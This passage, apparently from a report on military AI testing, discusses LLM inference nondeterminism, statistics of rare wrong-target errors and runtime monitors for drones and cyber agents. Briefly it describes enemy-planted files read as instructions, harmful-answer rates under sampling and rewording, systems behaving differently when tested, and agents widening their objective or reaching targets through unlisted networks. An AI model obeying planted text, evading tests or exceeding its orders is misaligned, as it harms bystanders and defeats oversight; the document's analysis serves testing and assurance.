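Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, used this formula to explain why the same model gives different answers on different GPUs, the chips that run most large networks. They measured the gap between the top two scores at 2.6 million output positions from three small models. The gap was under 0.1 at about 1% of positions. A gap of 0.1 corresponds to a 52.5% to 47.5% split between the two options. In the 16-bit arithmetic that most servers use, switching to another type of GPU typically changed the gap by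 about 0.06.

A very rough estimate from those figures is that 0.3% of tokens would flip. About 45% of pairs of runs would then differ within 200 tokens, and about 95% within 1,000. An agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens while planning an intrusion would almost certainly word its plan differently on a different chip.

Computing with more digits makes flips rarer. Cooper and colleagues found that the number of near-ties shrinks roughly in proportion to the gap, so ten times the precision means about a tenth as many flips. To eliminate flips entirely, engineers have to fix the order of the additions.

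### Server load

A common explanation for the changing order is that a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. He tested this by repeatedly multiplying the same two grids of numbers on a GPU, and got exactly the same result every time. When generating text, language models hardly ever use operations whose result depends on which core finishes first.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is that a server handles requests from many users in batches. When a batch is large, each core can work through whole sums by itself, but when it is small, the software may keep the cores busy by splitting one long sum among several of them and adding the parts at the end. Splitting the sum changes how the numbers are grouped, which changes the rounding.

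A calculation is batch-invariant if each request gets exactly the same result however many other requests the server processes with it. Most of the fast routines that servers use aren't batch-invariant, so a user's answer depends on how busy the server is. An intelligence officer who repeats a query during a crisis, when the whole headquarters is using the same server, may get a different list of targets for that reason alone.

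Horace He asked a large Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", which is also correct. When He switched to routines that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

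The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. Makers of server software soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the version built for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

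Later work has been partly about which requests determinism slows down. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for a deterministic answer could force every other request in its batch through the slower routines, which cut the server's output by 56%. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, LLM-42 instead generates text the fast way, checks it at intervals against a fixed-order calculation, and goes back if the two disagree. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary fast routines and pads the batches to control their shape. On three large models, it processed 15% to 324% more than batch-invariant methods.

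A server's "deterministic" setting may still allow results to vary. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested such settings in SGLang and vLLM, another popular server program. They varied the batch and other time-saving steps, such as processing a long prompt in pieces or reusing stored work from an earlier request. Three of the four configurations they tried gave exactly the same scores every time with a Llama model, but all four gave scores that varied in every kind of test with Google's Gemma3-4B. In both vLLM configurations, none of 90 comparisons matched when the server cut the prompt into pieces of different sizes.

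A mismatch in the scores does not necessarily change the text, and Qin and colleagues do not regard every mismatch as a bug. But a military buyer who had tested one model in a deterministic mode could not assume that the mode would work for the next model. Qin and colleagues' own server program, Vosti, comes with a computer-checked proof that batching and stored work cannot change the scores. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It ran faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but slower than either program's normal mode.

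Variation caused by changing batch sizes does not affect a small control network that runs on a drone's own chip, because the network handles one camera image at a time and no other users share the chip. Agents that depend on a shared data centre are much more exposed to it.

### Precision and hardware

Servers save memory and time by storing numbers in short formats. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, so it stores 1.00012 as 1. FP16 also uses 16 bits but keeps about three digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps about seven.

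Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, more than 90% of the answers to MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, diverged at some point between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

The text varied much more than the score. In BF16, the model's accuracy on MATH500 had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point across the 12 set-ups. The standard deviation was about nine points on AIME'24, a mathematics exam, but that exam has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than three points.

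Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and time compared with BF16. The team's LayerCast method uses 34% less memory than full FP32 by storing most of the network in BF16 and converting each part to FP32 just before using it. Fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with this method.

Two studies from September 2026 separate the effects of number format and chip. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware. Their six main models had between 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats, but repeated runs within either format were identical. An investigator whose computer used a different format from the original system might therefore be unable to reproduce a logged decision, even though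 the original system was repeatable.

Doing all the calculations in FP32 made the two versions of the smallest model agree on 88% or 89% of prompts and added 38% to the response time. Du and colleagues tried a partial fix that recalculates only the last stage in FP32, and only when the top two scores are nearly tied. It raised agreement on a set of mathematics problems from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the response time. It no longer helped at a batch size of eight, so it is poorly suited to a busy server.

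The choice of chip matters about as much. Cooper and colleagues compared Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, using models of 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters on four sets of problems. In BF16, the models produced different text on at least one pair of chips for between 31% and 100% of the problems. LayerCast reduced this to at most about 0.5%.

Their own method, ReproFuse, fixes the order of addition in the layers that do most of the computation. It removed the differences in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set, and in the twelfth only one problem still diverged. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. However, it cannot use the chips' fastest circuits, whose rounding differs between chip generations. For typical token-by-token generation, its main calculations took 2.4 times as long as they would on those circuits.

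All three chips came from one maker, and Cooper and colleagues regard exact agreement between different makers' chips as an open problem. That is a concern for ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned cyber agent, which is supposed to copy itself onto different kinds of machine. If each copy ran its own model, copies with the same instructions and seed could still choose differently because they were on different machines.

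A changed word does not always change what a system does. Du and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model write programs in both formats. The two programs matched token for token on only 26.2% of the tasks, but on 97.6% they either both passed the tests or both failed. On 19% of mathematics problems, the same model was right in one format and wrong in the other, even though its overall scores were nearly equal, at 27% and 28%. A different model, which solved 66% of the problems, switched between right and wrong on only 2%. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but rounding could plausibly matter most on tasks that a model can barely do.

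Du and colleagues also found that digits were eight times over-represented among the tokens that flipped. This matters for targeting because internet addresses and map coordinates consist of digits. When an agent copies an address from its orders, two digits will rarely be almost equally probable, so a flip is unlikely. The danger is greater when the agent has to calculate a position or recall an address from much earlier in its work.

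Rounding is a smaller problem for steering than for choosing a target. If a network outputs a rudder angle of 4.00001 degrees on one chip and 4.00002 on another, the drone flies almost the same path. But if the drone has to choose between two lorries with close scores, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one it follows.

### What exact arithmetic leaves in place

Exact arithmetic guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard instructions included the date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model slightly different text, although the task had looked the same to the researchers. In the worst case, the date change alone made outputs diverge on 37.6% of problems, where they would otherwise have agreed. A military agent's input might also include the time, the weather and the latest intelligence reports, so it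 would almost never receive the same input twice.

#### Training seeds

Training uses random numbers generated from a seed. The seed determines the network's starting values and the order of its training examples, and in reinforcement learning it also affects which actions the network tries. Two networks with the same design and data but different seeds can therefore learn to behave differently.

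In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a control network for a simulated two-legged runner ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a reader might have taken them for two different methods.

Such differences may not show up in ordinary test scores. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. The classifiers scored almost the same on ordinary test photographs, but their scores varied much more on degraded images, such as pixelated ones. If an army replaced a classifier with a retrained one, the new classifier could match the old one on the test range but perform differently in smoke.

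A network's weights are fixed once training ends, so this kind of variation appears between versions of a system, not between launches of the same version. Every drone with the same network shares its mistakes. Engineers can use the differences between versions by training five classifiers from five seeds and having the drone break off its attack unless all five agree. This would catch some errors that depend on chance in training. It would probably not save the lorry carrying drainpipes, because all five networks may mistake it for a rocket launcher if the training data included no such lorry.

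#### Feedback from the surroundings

A control network's actions affect its next inputs. Suppose a gust pushes a drone one millimetre off its earlier path, and the difference doubles every second. After 12 seconds it is about four metres, which could be enough for one lorry to hide another from the camera. Even a fully deterministic network may then follow a different lorry. Good controllers usually correct small errors, so this growth is most likely when the network has to choose, for instance when two vehicles cross.

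Swift, a racing drone built at the University of Zurich, shows how much the outcome can vary even on a fixed course. A network trained by reinforcement learning flew it using only its onboard sensors. In results published in 2023, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Four of its ten defeats followed a collision with the opponent, and four a collision with a gate. The same network faced different conditions in each race because the opponents, the air and small errors in its sensors varied.

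An agent in a computer network gets the same kind of feedback. A server may answer in half a second on one run and time out on the next, and the agent might then treat the server as down and try a neighbouring one. An enemy can also change the agent's surroundings on purpose.

#### Memory and other agents

Many agents keep notes between tasks. If an agent once noted that an address belonged to the enemy, it may act on that note months later, after a dental practice has taken over the address. Two initially identical copies of an agent will behave differently as their notes diverge. Operators can remove this variation by restoring the same memory before each mission, but the agent then also loses anything useful it has learned.

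When several agents work together, the timing of their messages becomes another cause of variation. Five agents can report to a coordinator in 120 orders. If the coordinator is a language model that reads the reports as one text, each order is a different input. The software could wait for all five reports and then sort them, but every mission would then be as slow as its slowest agent. Sorting would not help when the agents interfere directly, as when one resets a password that another is using.

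### The case for and against deterministic inference

Deterministic inference means running a trained network so that the same input and seed always give the same output. Its most obvious use is in investigating mistakes. If an agent breaks into the wrong company, investigators can rerun the same system on the recorded inputs and reproduce the choice. They can then change one thing at a time, for instance by removing an ambiguous sentence from the order, and see whether the agent still chooses the wrong target. Without repeatability, a different result might be due to server load rather than the change they made.

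Testers also benefit, because when a new version of a targeting system picks a different building in a recorded case, they can be sure that the new version is the reason. For this they have to keep the seed, the exact inputs, the network, the software, the number format and the type of chip.

A repeated choice can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues state that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still output tokens that differ from those the model should have produced. Repeatability also doesn't correct a misidentification, as the drainpipe lorry showed. A commander who sees the same recommendation ten times learns nothing about whether it is right, but may well trust it more.

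*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that determinism can make a dangerous system look safe. A language model can give many different answers to the same prompt, but greedy decoding shows only one of them. Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, but the greedy answer is harmless. A tester who looks only at the greedy answer will record no risk. If users then draw 16 independent answers, the chance that at least one is harmful is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%.

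The arithmetic is right, but the paper is weaker evidence about how often this happens, because its captions describe some of the values as simulated. Joshi and colleagues also accept determinism for debugging and for checking new versions, but they oppose making it the normal way to test and use language models.

Much of their objection is to greedy decoding, which exact arithmetic does not require. The calculations are slower, but a tester can still sample at temperature 1, run the same case with 1,000 recorded seeds to see the range of behaviour, and replay any run that went wrong.

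Their argument still applies to an army that fields a greedy system and tests each case once. With exact arithmetic, the hidden 1% would never appear for the tested input. But a cloud passing over the road changes the image, and the system might then rank the harmful option first. Testers of a greedy system therefore need many slightly different versions of each case.

Joshi and colleagues also point out that determinism makes a successful attack on a model easier to repeat. For a weapon, this may be the more serious drawback. An enemy who finds a paint pattern that makes a deterministic classifier label a bus as a tank can reuse it with the same result if conditions are similar enough. Some randomness would make the trick less reliable, though an enemy might be satisfied if it worked half the time.

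Armed forces have long used unpredictability to keep the enemy from preparing an ambush, which is a reason to vary a drone's route or time of arrival. There seems to be no military reason to vary which lorry it attacks once the commander has chosen one. Designers could sample the route but take the highest-scoring option when identifying the target, with almost no loss of speed.

### How to find out what matters in the field

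Yuan, Du, Cooper and their colleagues counted differences in text and in answers to test problems, mostly in models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. They found that variation is common and that engineers can remove much of it, but they did not measure how often it sends a weapon or an agent to the wrong target.

To measure how much chance contributes to targeting errors, an army could replay each of 100 recorded missions 50 times. Suppose that 8% of all the runs end at the wrong target. Chance plays no part in these errors if eight missions go wrong on every run and the other 92 never do, but it explains all of them if every mission goes wrong on about four of its 50 runs.

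The testers could then remove one cause of variation at a time by fixing the seed, switching to exact arithmetic, restoring the same memory and making the agents report in a set order. After each change, they would count the wrong targets again. They could also test networks trained from other seeds to learn whether the result holds for the design in general or only for one lucky copy.

A recording can test a drone only until it acts differently than it did on the recorded mission, because the film does not change when the drone turns left instead of right. After that, the testers would need a simulator, and the result would depend on how realistic the simulator was. They would also need complete records from real missions to choose the cases. A drone that returns can supply these, but an agent that stays silent inside an enemy network may leave few records to replay.

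The answer would affect how the army should spend its money. If chance caused most of the wrong-target actions, lower temperatures and exact arithmetic would be worth the loss of speed. If the same missions failed every time, the army would do better to spend the money on training data, clearer orders and more accurate intelligence.

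## Whether rare attacks on the wrong target can be measured before use

After removing as much variation as it can, an army may want to know how often the finished system will attack the wrong target. If the system does so in one mission in ten, testers can estimate the rate by running a few hundred test missions. A system that has never gone wrong in testing is much harder to judge, because its error rate may be very low or the testers may have run too few trials to see an error.

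### The 3/n rule

If a system attacks the wrong target with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that could still plausibly produce a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

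After 300 trials without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error. The 95% means that a system with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would get through all 30,000 without an error only 5% of the time.

A good system can easily fail this test. One that errs on average once in 20,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. Testers who planned to allow one error would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. If the engineers retrain the network to remove the error, they have a new system and, strictly speaking, must start the trials again.

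Measuring ordinary scatter takes far fewer trials than measuring rare attacks on the wrong target. A few dozen drops give a useful estimate of a bomb's circular error probable (CEP), because every landing point adds information about the spread. A launch in which a drone follows the right lorry only adds one more success to the count.

Thirty thousand one-hour flights would take a single test drone more than three years of continuous flying. A simulator is much faster, but it measures the error rate only in simulation. Civil aviation sets a far stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite as a model of safety engineering. Proving by flight testing alone that an aircraft meets this target would take three billion hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft. Aviation regulators therefore also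 rely on other evidence, such as deterministic flight software and an analysis of how each part can fail.

A clean test record is also weaker evidence if the checks miss some errors. If the checking software catches only half of them, 30,000 clean trials support an upper bound on the error rate of 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. Developers can search old test records for errors they missed, as Anthropic did in 2026 with transcripts of its cyber evaluations.

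### From single actions to whole missions

An error rate of 1 in 10,000 per action is less impressive when an agent takes 1,000 actions on a mission. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

To reduce the chance of attacking a wrong target to 1% per mission of 1,000 actions, the rate per action has to fall to about 1 in 100,000, and showing that takes 300,000 actions without such an attack. Testers could collect them by running 300 complete missions. Counting whole missions is sounder than counting actions, because the result does not depend on the actions within a mission being independent.

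Complete missions are expensive to run, so testers may start the agent partway through a task and test each stage separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what testers can conclude when these tests find no failures. They were writing about dangerous multi-step tasks in general, but an intrusion into the wrong company can have the same structure. Suppose such an intrusion requires four mistakes in sequence: the agent leaves the permitted network, picks up a neighbouring company's password, logs in with it and runs its payload there. Testers start the agent ten times at each stage, and it never makes the next mistake.

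At 97.5% confidence, those 40 clean trials are compatible with a chance of a mistake as high as about 8.8% at every stage. If the agent goes back to the beginning whenever it doesn't make the next mistake, it needs four mistakes in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 16,600. The chance of the full sequence then stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one stage. If the agent keeps its progress instead, the chance stays below 1% for only 10 attempts. An agent that remembers a password it has found is closer to this second case.

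Both figures are valid only if each mistake is no more likely in the field than it was from the prepared starting points, which the test cannot check. Multiplying the rates of two mistakes also understates the danger if they share a hidden cause. Suppose each happens on 1% of missions. If they are independent, both will happen on one mission in 10,000. If an outdated address list causes both, they will happen together on one mission in 100, which is 100 times as often.

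### Repeated scenarios and shared errors

Independence matters just as much when testers count whole missions. Suppose the 30,000 clean trials are 300 runs of each of 100 scenarios. Runs of the same scenario have the same road, lorries and light, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, $\rho$. When errors are rare, a correlation of 0.5 means that if one run of a scenario goes wrong, another run of the same scenario has roughly a 50% chance of going wrong too.

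With $m$ runs of each scenario, $N$ runs are worth approximately this many independent trials:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{30{,}000}{1 + 299 \times 0.5} \approx 200$$

The upper bound on the error rate is then 3/200, or 1.5%, which is 150 times the 1 in 10,000 that the testers thought they had shown. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the true value will differ from system to system. But even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce the 30,000 runs to about 7,500 independent trials and raise the bound to 1 in 2,500.

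More runs of the same scenarios would barely help. At a correlation of 0.5, a million runs of those 100 scenarios would give only about as much information as 200 independent trials. For a fully deterministic system with exactly repeated inputs, the correlation is 1 and the runs are equivalent to 100 trials, one for each scenario. An army that wants to know the error rate should therefore run 30,000 different scenarios once each. Replaying the same mission 50 times helps to find the cause of an error but is a poor way to measure how common errors are.

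Different test scenarios can also all omit the same situation. If a program generates 30,000 road scenes by changing the weather, the paint and the camera angle, but never adds a lorry carrying drainpipes, none of the scenes will reveal a mistake that the network makes only when it sees such a lorry.

The same problem affects a fleet in which every drone runs a copy of one network. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones at once, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong object. On average, one drone per launch will do so. If the errors are independent, ten or more drones will attack the wrong object in only about one launch in nine million. If all the copies make the same error under the same conditions, no drone will attack the wrong object in 999 launches out of 1,000, and all 1,000 drones will in the remaining one. Tests on one drone at a time would give the same error rate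 in both cases.

Richard and colleagues warn that fleets built on one or two foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many agents run on, can fail together in ways that tests of single systems cannot reveal. One remedy they discuss is buying from several suppliers, but this would help only if the suppliers' models made different mistakes, which is doubtful if they all learned from similar images.

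### What repeated tests of agents have found

Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistently current agents behave. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that can browse the web and handle files. In τ-bench, the agent works in simulated airline customer service. The researchers ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the supplier allowed it.

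The outcome-consistency score for a single task is $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. The overall score is the average across all tasks. Four successes in five runs score $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. Five successes and five failures both score 1, so an agent that breaks into the wrong company every time counts as perfectly consistent.

Over the 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes it harder for a tester to list the sequences of actions an agent might take.

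The newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at recognising which tasks they would fail, and some of the latest were worse. This weakness matters for weapons that are supposed to consult a person when they are unsure. A targeting agent that had it might correctly report that it is right 95% of the time but be unable to flag the other 5% for a person to check.

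The experiment was not designed to find rare errors. A drone that follows the wrong lorry on 8% of launches would have a 66% chance of completing five runs without an error and receiving a perfect score. A system that succeeds at random half the time should score zero, but would average 0.2 over five runs because the sample is so small.

A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Proving an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would require a far more accurate test set, because a handful of mislabelled cases could outnumber the real failures.

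The classical definition of reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why engineers cannot simply apply this definition to agents. To estimate the probability, testers need an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed conditions. An agent inside an unfamiliar network has no known mix of tasks, so its testers have no single failure rate to estimate. They can estimate a rate for the tests they chose, but they then have to argue that the field will be similar to those tests.

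### Forecasting failures from smaller tests

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures without running tens of thousands of trials. For a single choice by a neural policy, a tester can read the probability directly from the software. The drone's software calculates an 8% probability of following lorry B before it makes the random draw, so the tester can check that number for each image without launching the drone. But the tester has to know that B is the wrong lorry, and the number does not cover later choices, which depend on where the drone goes next.

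Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the same kind of information from language models. Some prompts are much more likely than others to cause a harmful answer, and the riskiest prompt in a large set is usually riskier than the riskiest in a small one. They found that this maximum risk grows fairly regularly with the size of the set. If $p$ is the probability that the riskiest of $n$ prompts causes a harmful answer, $-\ln p$ shrinks by about the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold.

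Suppose the same pattern held for road scenes, and the drone had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the wrong lorry in the riskiest of 100 scenes and a 1 in 1,000 chance in the riskiest of 1,000. The values of $-\ln p$ are 9.2 and 6.9, so each tenfold increase in the number of scenes multiplies $-\ln p$ by 0.75. It would then be 5.2 for the riskiest of 10,000 scenes, a chance of about 1 in 180, and 3.9 for the riskiest of 100,000, a chance of about 1 in 49.

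Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against measurements on larger sets of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for a developer deciding whether to look harder, but for a weapon, a tenfold error could be the difference between one wrong attack in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The forecasts covered sets of prompts at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, and each relied on only the ten riskiest prompts in the test set. They concerned Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are now old, and most were about the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence.

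Later work makes the failures more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often. They collected answers from the altered model and gave each one a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This technique is called importance sampling. If the altered model fails on 50 of 500 answers, and each of those failures is 1,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated rate is

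$$\frac{50 \times 0.001}{500} = 0.0001$$

The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It needs access to the model's weights, so an army that rents a model through a cloud service would need the supplier to apply it. Angell and colleagues tested it on small models giving single answers, not on agents that act over many steps.

The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), if the altered model rarely produces some of the original's failures, the few it does produce get enormous weights, which makes the estimate unstable or can cause it to collapse. For example, engineers might alter a drone's network so that it often confuses two similar lorries. They could then estimate well how often the original makes that error, but still miss a different one, such as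 confusing a bus with a tank.

Angell and colleagues also found that small changes of wording could have very large effects. They took 309 harmful requests, had another model reword each one 25 times without trying to trick the target model, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version. For one request, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. If targeting agents are anywhere near as sensitive, an error rate measured with one wording of an order may be badly wrong when an officer phrases it differently. Testing many wordings helps, since in the same study estimates from 30% of the reworded requests reliably forecast the worst cases among the rest.

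*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) examines how likely the next run is to show a kind of failure that testers have not seen. A classic estimate, by the statistician I. J. Good, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 1,000 runs have produced 12 kinds of failure, and five of them appeared only once, the next run has about a 0.5% chance of producing a new kind.

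Testers who keep checking such an estimate are likely to stop when it happens to be low. The bound from Li and colleagues' method remains valid however often testers check and whenever they stop. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than simpler methods based on Good's estimate. Someone still has to decide what counts as a new kind of failure, and the basic version requires independent test cases drawn from the same mix of tasks that the system will face in use.

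### When the enemy chooses the inputs

In war, an enemy can change that mix. A measured error rate is an average over many types of scene:

$$\bar{p} = \sum_i w_i p_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of scenes that are of type $i$, and $p_i$ is the error rate on that type. Suppose the classifier that confuses pipe lorries with rocket launchers makes no other mistake, and a pipe lorry appears in one scene in 50,000. Its average error rate is then 1 in 50,000. It has a 55% chance of making no errors in 30,000 random trials, and if it makes none, the testers will correctly conclude that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000.

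If the enemy learns of the mistake and arranges for pipe lorries to appear in half the scenes, the error rate becomes 50%. The network is the same and the testers' arithmetic was right, but the mix of scenes has changed since they measured it. An enemy who controls the inputs can choose the type of scene with the highest $p_i$, and even a large random sample may contain no scenes of that type.

Testers can hire a red team, which plays the enemy and searches for inputs that cause errors. This finds weaknesses much better than random trials do, but it does not produce a bound like 3/n. Even if a red team tries 30,000 tricks and they all fail, nobody knows whether the enemy's tricks will resemble them. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice while missing others. Their forecasts do not cover adversaries who adapt, and Rabanser and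 colleagues did not test deliberate attacks.

Cyber agents are especially exposed, because the enemy owns the network and can write much of what the agent reads there. Richard and colleagues note that language models may treat text they retrieve as an instruction. The enemy could leave a file saying that the headquarters has moved, and give a hospital's address as the new one.

An enemy can also try many times. With sampling off, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Angell and colleagues tested, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. An enemy who has captured a drone or has a copy of the model inside an agent could run a search like this in private and use only the inputs that work.

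This argument has limits, because enemies often do not know which network they are facing and may lack the time or materials to exploit a weakness they have found. A measured error rate may therefore be a fair guide at first, but it becomes less reliable as the enemy learns, and the army may not notice when it no longer holds. Ukraine's Excalibur shells, for example, were accurate until Russia adapted its jamming.

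The system may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Test results with no attacks on the wrong target would then show only how it behaves under test conditions, however many trials the testers ran.

### What military testers can still claim

Richard and colleagues looked at whether established military testing can handle problems like these. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents and interviewed about a dozen specialists. The table lists the eight assumptions they found behind the practices, with an example of how each could fail for an agent sent into an enemy network.

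| What testers assume | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| They can describe and group the system's possible behaviour | The agent finds a route that nobody included in the test plan |
| They can specify its inputs | The agent opens a file that the enemy planted |
| Its tools and connections stay fixed | A unit gives the agent a new scanning tool after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Notes kept from one trial change what the agent does in the next |
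| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows although its software stays the same |
| Its objective stays fixed | The agent widens "disable the server" to cover the whole hosting company |
| Parts behave together as they did separately | One agent passes on a doubtful address and the next treats it as confirmed |
| A person can understand the system and stop it in time | The intrusion is over before the supervisor reads about it |

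Several of these assumptions already fail for other systems. For example, an enemy can plant a misleading object in front of an ordinary classifier. Agents are unusual because they weaken all eight at once. The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. On combining parts, Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which two models each complied with fewer than 3% of malicious requests, but an attacker who used them together got unsafe results 43% of the time. For most of the other assumptions, Richard and colleagues infer the weakness from how agents work rather than from field tests.

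They conclude that testers cannot support a broad claim such as "the agent is reliable", but could support narrower claims as testing methods mature. Testers could limit a claim to a particular role and set of conditions. They could judge every step the agent takes as well as the final result, so that a run that reaches the right server through a hospital's systems counts as a failure. Software could check the most dangerous actions against written rules before the agent carries them out. Testers could also repeat the same tasks to measure the normal variation, so that they would notice a later change.

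A claim built this way might be that an agent with a named set of tools, starting with an empty memory, touches an unlisted machine on fewer than 1% of missions against one type of network. About 300 independent missions with no such contact would support it. A commander would like to know far more, but the claim can be checked, and the commander can see when a planned mission falls outside it.

Some evidence can come only from use. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system that passed its tests. Operators would give the copy some of the same inputs as the system in service and compare their behaviour. They also want test evidence to have an expiry date, and a named person to be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. Both ideas suit a setting in which the enemy learns, although a frozen copy would not help against a trick that fools both versions.

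### What evidence would settle the question

Supporters and critics of the error-rate view disagree about whether a rate measured beforehand predicts the rate in use. An army could test this by publishing a predicted error rate and then running the system on real missions without letting it fire. The system would record which object it would have attacked, people would choose the actual targets, and investigators would later establish what each object was.

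Suppose the prediction is at most one wrong choice in 1,000, and the army checks 3,000 missions varied enough to count as independent. It should see three errors or fewer on average. If the prediction were right, ten or more errors would happen by chance only about once in 900 such trials, so that many would be strong evidence against it. One successful trial would not prove much about other places. The army would need to repeat the comparison in different regions, after each new version of the network, and after a red team with its own copy had spent several weeks looking for weaknesses.

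No armed force appears to have published a comparison of predicted and actual error rates for a neural targeting system. If predictions were accurate to within a factor of two or three across several systems, the case for relying on a known error rate would be much stronger. Commanders should not rely on test results to decide whether an attack is lawful if field rates are often ten times higher, as they were for Israel's M85 submunitions.

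The method works less well for cyber agents, because an agent that takes no action gets no information about what would have happened next. An army could instead build decoy networks from records of real ones, including neighbouring companies, out-of-date addresses and planted files, and keep them secret from the supplier until the test. The usefulness of the result would depend on how closely the decoys resembled the networks the agent later entered.

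Three thousand trial missions without an error can show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, but showing that it is below 1 in a million would take three million error-free missions. Assurance at that level will have to come from something other than counting the network's mistakes.

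## Whether limits enforced outside the network hold

An army that cannot run enough trials to show a very low error rate can try to prove something narrower. Nobody can yet prove that a targeting network will always choose the right target, but it may be possible to prove that a drone will stay inside a set area, or that a software agent will connect only to computers on a list, whatever the network chooses. Such a proof holds only if its assumptions about the machine are true, and it covers only things that a sensor or a program can check.

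### A monitor and a backup controller

Runtime assurance usually follows a design called the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for trying out new controllers safely on dangerous machinery. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. On a drone, a neural policy would be the untrusted controller, and the following cycle would repeat many times a second:

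1. The network proposes an action, such as flying on towards a lorry.
2. The monitor uses a model of the drone's motion to predict its position and speed after that action.
3. The monitor checks whether the safe controller could still keep the drone inside the permitted area from there.
4. If so, the drone carries out the network's action. If not, the safe controller takes over, for instance by braking.

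The third step is necessary because a drone can be inside the area and already moving too fast to stop. Suppose it flies straight at the boundary at 30 metres per second, takes half a second to respond, and can brake at 10 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

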